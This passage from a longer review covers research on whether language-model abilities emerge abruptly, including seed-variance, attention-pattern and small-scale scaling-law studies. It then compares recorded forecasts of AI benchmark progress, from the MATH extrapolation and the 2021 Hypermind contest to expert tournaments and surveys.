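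In their main experiment, the group trained small Transformers to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on numbers with 40. They trained models of each size from 200 random seeds. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, models that had learned a general method and models that had not, with few in between. As model size increased, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

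Suppose the chance that a model learns an ability is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes. A laboratory that trains one model at each size might see two failures followed by three successes, and report that the ability emerges at the third size. Another laboratory using the same design and data might see it emerge at the second or fourth. If each laboratory trained 200 models per size, both would see the share that learned the ability rise by about 20 percentage points from each size to the next.

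Zhao and colleagues use this result against both sides. When they replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, the two clusters remained, so the metric had not created them. But the size at which a single run first succeeds is not the smallest size that can succeed. Once models had enough layers, some runs succeeded at much smaller sizes than most did. There was still a real minimum, because one-layer models never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were.

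Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so the group took Qwen2.5, an open model, replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with random values, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of this text, the versions with half a billion parameters split into two clusters. One cluster scored 25% or more, while the other scored near 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because its models didn't give valid multiple-choice answers. All 80 versions with 1.5 billion parameters scored about 25% or more.

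The two clusters also appeared in the loss on MMLU questions, and a statistical test showed that they were very unlikely to be due to chance. The loss on the training text showed only one cluster. However, luck mainly affected whether a model learned the multiple-choice format, not whether it knew law or chemistry. Nobody has trained GPT-3 or PaLM many times, so the experiments can't show how much luck contributed to the jumps reported in 2022. They do show that one run per size isn't enough to locate a jump, and that a forecaster could at most give a probability for such an ability.

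### Learning where to look

Some of this luck can be explained by what happens inside the network. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a set of open language models with publicly available saved versions from throughout training. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each.

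One task was to complete a repeated string. The prompt contained the digits from 1 to 9 and then the digits from 1 to 8, and the model had to predict 9. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes succeeded, while some of the smaller ones never did. The larger models also learned the task earlier on average. The probability of the right token stayed very low for most of a run and then rose sharply between two saved versions. That probability is a continuous measure, so exact-match scoring can't explain the jump. Sudden improvement during training can also produce a jump when sizes are compared, because if all models train for the same time, the larger ones are more likely to have improved before training ends.

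The jump coincided with a change in a few attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to use. Before the jump, these heads spread their attention over the whole prompt. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and another to the token to copy, which is how induction heads work. Researchers call this pattern sparse because the attention falls on only a few tokens.

To test whether the patterns caused the improvement, the group took the model saved just before the jump and replaced the attention patterns in up to 16 of its heads with those from just after the jump. This change alone gave the earlier model most of the improvement, so it could already do the rest of the calculation but had not learned which tokens to attend to.

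The group then trained small Transformers on artificial puzzles where they knew the right pattern. One puzzle required each output to depend on 8 of 16 earlier bits. The model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but when the group nudged its attention towards the right bits, it learned the puzzle in under 1,000. Patterns took longer to learn when the model had more tokens to search through. These results hint that abilities that depend on finding a few relevant tokens in a long text may appear suddenly, but developers can't use them to predict a date or size.

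These models are small and the tasks are simple, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to models above a billion parameters or to harder abilities. They tracked single prompts because different examples of the same task improved at different times and relied on partly different heads. A score averaged over thousands of questions could therefore rise smoothly even if performance on each question jumped. Michaud's theory of scaling laws explains the smoothness of the overall loss in the same way.

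### What small models can tell about large ones

Even if abilities are hard to forecast, small experiments may predict other things. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (August 2026, revised October), Lourie, Cho and colleagues asked why researchers had found scaling laws unreliable below about 100 million parameters. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on a model with 268 million.

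The main problem was tuning, the choice of settings such as the learning rate. When the group tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are much more sensitive to these choices. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If researchers tune small models no more carefully than large ones, some of the difference in ability that looks like emergence may therefore come from bad settings.

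Even with good tuning, the laws were reliable only near the sizes used to fit them. When the group fitted the same law to several separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed within the range of sizes trained but diverged beyond it, because the estimates of the lowest possible loss varied widely.

They tried the approach on an old question about Transformers, whether the layers that keep a network's internal numbers in a manageable range should come before or after its main calculations. The field had taken nearly three years to settle on "before". They reached the same answer with small models, using about as much compute as a handful of training runs for a billion-parameter model. But when they fitted the curves so that each design could have its own lowest possible loss, the extrapolations eventually favoured "after". They chose "before" partly because it was easier to tune and did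 better at the sizes they had tested. They already knew the field's answer, so this was not a blind test of their judgment.

None of this predicts abilities. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale, but they argue that a developer choosing between two designs doesn't need to know what a model will be able to do. If models trained on the same text have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, the design that reaches each loss with less compute also reaches every ability with less compute, including abilities nobody has foreseen. A developer who changes the training text can't rely on this, because the same loss may then correspond to different abilities, and a threshold like Du's 2.2 may no longer apply.

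## Forecasts recorded in advance: benchmark tournaments and a survey of the field

No known forecast of double descent, grokking or GPT-3's test scores was both recorded before the result and specific enough to grade. For scaling laws and emergent abilities, OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4 come closest to this, but the company published them only after they had proved accurate. From 2021, though, people did record forecasts on a related question, how fast the best benchmark scores would rise.

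These forecasts are only a loose substitute for a record of what researchers expected from larger models. The best score on a benchmark can rise because of a larger model, better training text, a new way of prompting or the first serious attempt at the test, so someone who underestimates the score hasn't necessarily underestimated the effect of size. The forecasters also made their predictions after GPT-3 came out, so their errors aren't evidence of what people expected before it.

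### A model with 10³⁵ parameters

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. In one problem, the solver must find how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones; the answer is seven. A model gets credit only for the exact final answer. The researchers also gave six university students 20 problems each, with an hour to solve them and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

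Language models did far worse. After extra training on mathematics, GPT-2 scored 5.4% with 100 million parameters and 6.9% with 1.5 billion. The full-sized GPT-3, with eight solved problems in its prompt, scored 5.2%. To see what a larger model might do, the group assumed that accuracy rises by the same number of points each time the model grows by a given factor. A line through the smallest and largest GPT-2 models gives

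accuracy (%) = 5.4 + 1.28 · log₁₀(N / 10⁸)

where N is the number of parameters. By this formula, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, the score of the student who disliked mathematics. This is also the figure that Hendrycks and colleagues published. GPT-3 has about 10¹¹.

The extrapolation covers 26 orders of magnitude, from data that span little more than one. A power law through the same two scores would put 40% at about 4 × 10¹⁷ parameters. Nobody could build a model of either size, so the choice of curve didn't affect the group's conclusion that bigger versions of existing models would not solve MATH in the foreseeable future. They thought progress would require new algorithms, although they expected scale to solve most other text benchmarks.

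Two of their other results look more important now. Training on extra mathematical text raised the smallest GPT-2 to the level of a GPT-3 model 130 times its size that lacked this training. And when they had the largest GPT-2 generate its working, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, probably because an early mistake led to errors in the rest of the solution. They added that written working might help once models became more reliable.

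### The forecasts of August 2021

Jacob Steinhardt, who had helped create MATH, commissioned forecasts that August through Hypermind, a company that runs prediction contests. Between 60 and 70 people gave probabilities for the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for accurate forecasts, or about $20 per person for each yearly forecast.

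| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasts were much too low on mathematics, somewhat too low on exams, and slightly too high on altered images. The forecasters also gave a 90% confidence range for each result. The two vision results fell inside these ranges, but the two language results did not. If the ranges had been well calibrated and the four results independent, two or more misses would happen only about 5% of the time. But the results were not independent, because an advance in language models can raise both MATH and MMLU scores.

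The size of the error on MATH was also partly luck. Google published the 50.3% score, from its Minerva model, on June 30, 2022, the date the forecasts were for. The previous best was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if it had been for one day earlier.

This excuse doesn't apply to the forecasts for later years. The same people expected 31% by mid-2024 and 52% by mid-2025. Barnett (2021) posed the question *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* on the prediction website Metaculus, and it resolved at 94.8% on January 1, 2025.

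Minerva was a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical text. It wrote out its working, and Google took the most common answer from many attempts. Extending the line through the GPT-2 scores to PaLM's 540 billion parameters gives only about 10%, so Hendrycks and colleagues may have been right that size alone would not be enough. But they had called for conceptual breakthroughs, and the improvement took about 15 months and came mostly from more mathematical text and a better way of getting answers out of the model.

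Steinhardt had thought the forecasts were too high. In August 2021 he wrote that the prediction of 52% by 2025 surprised him, and that he wasn't sure even the top of his own range would have included 50%. He published these doubts ten months before Minerva's results proved them wrong, so they are unusually good evidence of what an expert expected. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who posted his own predictions, had the same doubts.

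Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, also underestimated progress on MATH. Steinhardt had separately paid the group about $2,500, and its members could enter any range they liked. They gave only about a 25% chance that the best score would be above 50% in 2026, and Minerva reached that level in 2022. The Hypermind forecasters' errors are therefore probably not fully explained by their small $20 incentive or by the website's limit on how wide a range they could enter.

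A better criticism is that the ranges should have been wider for a new benchmark that few people had worked on. On LAMBADA, for example, where a model must supply the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release.

### Were researchers worse than forecasters?

After the first results, Steinhardt guessed that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the forecasters. He based this on his own surprise, his sense that he expected faster progress than most colleagues, and at least one person's remark that MATH was a pointless benchmark because it was so far beyond any model. He acknowledged that nobody had recorded researchers' predictions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, nevertheless cites him for the unqualified claim that experts "underpredicted progress even more".

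In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the next round, June 2023, with his reasons. The best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions, so he had slightly overestimated MATH and underestimated MMLU. The Hypermind forecasters also did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was far above the range they had forecast. Steinhardt had publicly warned that their MMLU median, then 72.5%, looked too low, because combining two published methods would probably give about 74%.

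His written reasons allow a closer check of his forecast than the scores do. He had named most of the improvements that raised the MATH score, but he calculated the effect of larger models as if the amount of training data would stay the same, forgetting the part of the Hoffmann group's findings from that spring that concerned data. So a forecast can be about right even when the reasoning behind it misses something important.

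The definition of "best score" mattered too. The rules for MATH excluded calculators, but shortly after the deadline, researchers reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code.

Steinhardt offered two reasons why experts looked better in the second year. Experts who choose to register forecasts may be more accurate than those who don't, and people probably think harder about a formal prediction than about a casual remark. If the second reason is right, it also applies to the five findings, because much of the evidence about what researchers expected is informal remarks.

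### Experts against superforecasters

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger comparison, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 participants. Some were experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term predictions. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages and had incentives both to forecast accurately and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

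By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
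| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more, perhaps partly because they followed AI news less closely. In the first stage, around the time of Minerva's release, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. They raised their forecasts substantially by the final stage.

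The experts may have been more accurate about AI because specialists tend to be optimistic about their own subject, rather than because they understood it better. Experts in each field expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about carbon capture. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, partly because both were too optimistic about climate technology.

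The typical participant also couldn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. The institute points out that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which these rules predict well. Predicting no change would have done very badly on MATH, though.

Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. A review of Metaculus predictions published by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions. The analysis found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred. The well-known underestimates of progress on MATH and MMLU came from the years just after that, and people may remember them because they were so large.

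### Forecasts for 2025 and later

A newer set of one-year forecasts did much better. At the end of 2024, 421 people predicted how AI would progress during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
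| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecast for FrontierMath is less remarkable than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, so people who answered late had much less further progress to predict. The forecasters also differed from those of 2021. Most had heard of the survey through social media or an AI newsletter, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. It isn't possible to tell whether forecasting had improved or the survey had attracted optimists whose expectations happened to match that year's progress.

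Although these forecasters predicted test scores well, they underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion.

Other forecasts reach much further ahead. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (November 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Most of the panel's forecasts implied much slower progress than AI company leaders had warned of.

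Researchers can now use the same panel to follow changes of mind as they happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes how panelists revisited a question they had first answered in the summer of 2025. Their earlier answers are on record, so hindsight bias can't alter them.

### What language researchers thought of scale

The 2022 survey of NLP researchers by Michael and colleagues comes closer than forecasting contests to sampling the researchers whose expectations the five findings contradicted. Anyone doing NLP research could take it, but the reported results cover only people with at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 met that requirement, about 5% of the 6,323 researchers who did.

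The survey asked respondents whether they agreed with statements on disputed topics, with four possible answers and no neutral one. At the end of each part, respondents also guessed what share of their colleagues would agree, choosing among five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. The statement on scale was that existing techniques, scaled up with the computing and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically "any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Only 17% agreed, but respondents had guessed 47% on average, the largest gap in the survey.

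Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of huge models did not reflect what most of the field thought. Researchers hear each other's views mainly through talks, papers and social media, where a confident minority can be visible far out of proportion to its size.

They also consider that respondents who had no idea what their colleagues thought may have chosen the middle range, which would pull the average guess towards 50% on every topic. This probably accounts for some of the gap, but it can't explain the answers to two other statements, that some important problems would require explicit linguistic structure and that some would require assumptions designed by experts. About half of respondents agreed with each, so guesses in the middle would have been right. The average guesses were at least 12 points too low. So respondents did overestimate their colleagues' faith in scale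 and underestimate their faith in linguistics.

Confidence did not predict accuracy either. The few who said they were completely confident in their guesses were off by 20.9 points on average, compared with 18.5 for those who were slightly confident.

The 83% who rejected the statement had not predicted that larger models would stop improving. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps toward artificial general intelligence.

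The survey also took place two years after GPT-3 appeared, too late to show what the field had expected of it, and had no questions about double descent or grokking. People can still score some of its predictions. For example, 30% of respondents expected funding and jobs in their field to fall by at least half from their peak within ten years, and 61% thought at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would probably take clear inspiration from modern linguistics or cognitive science.
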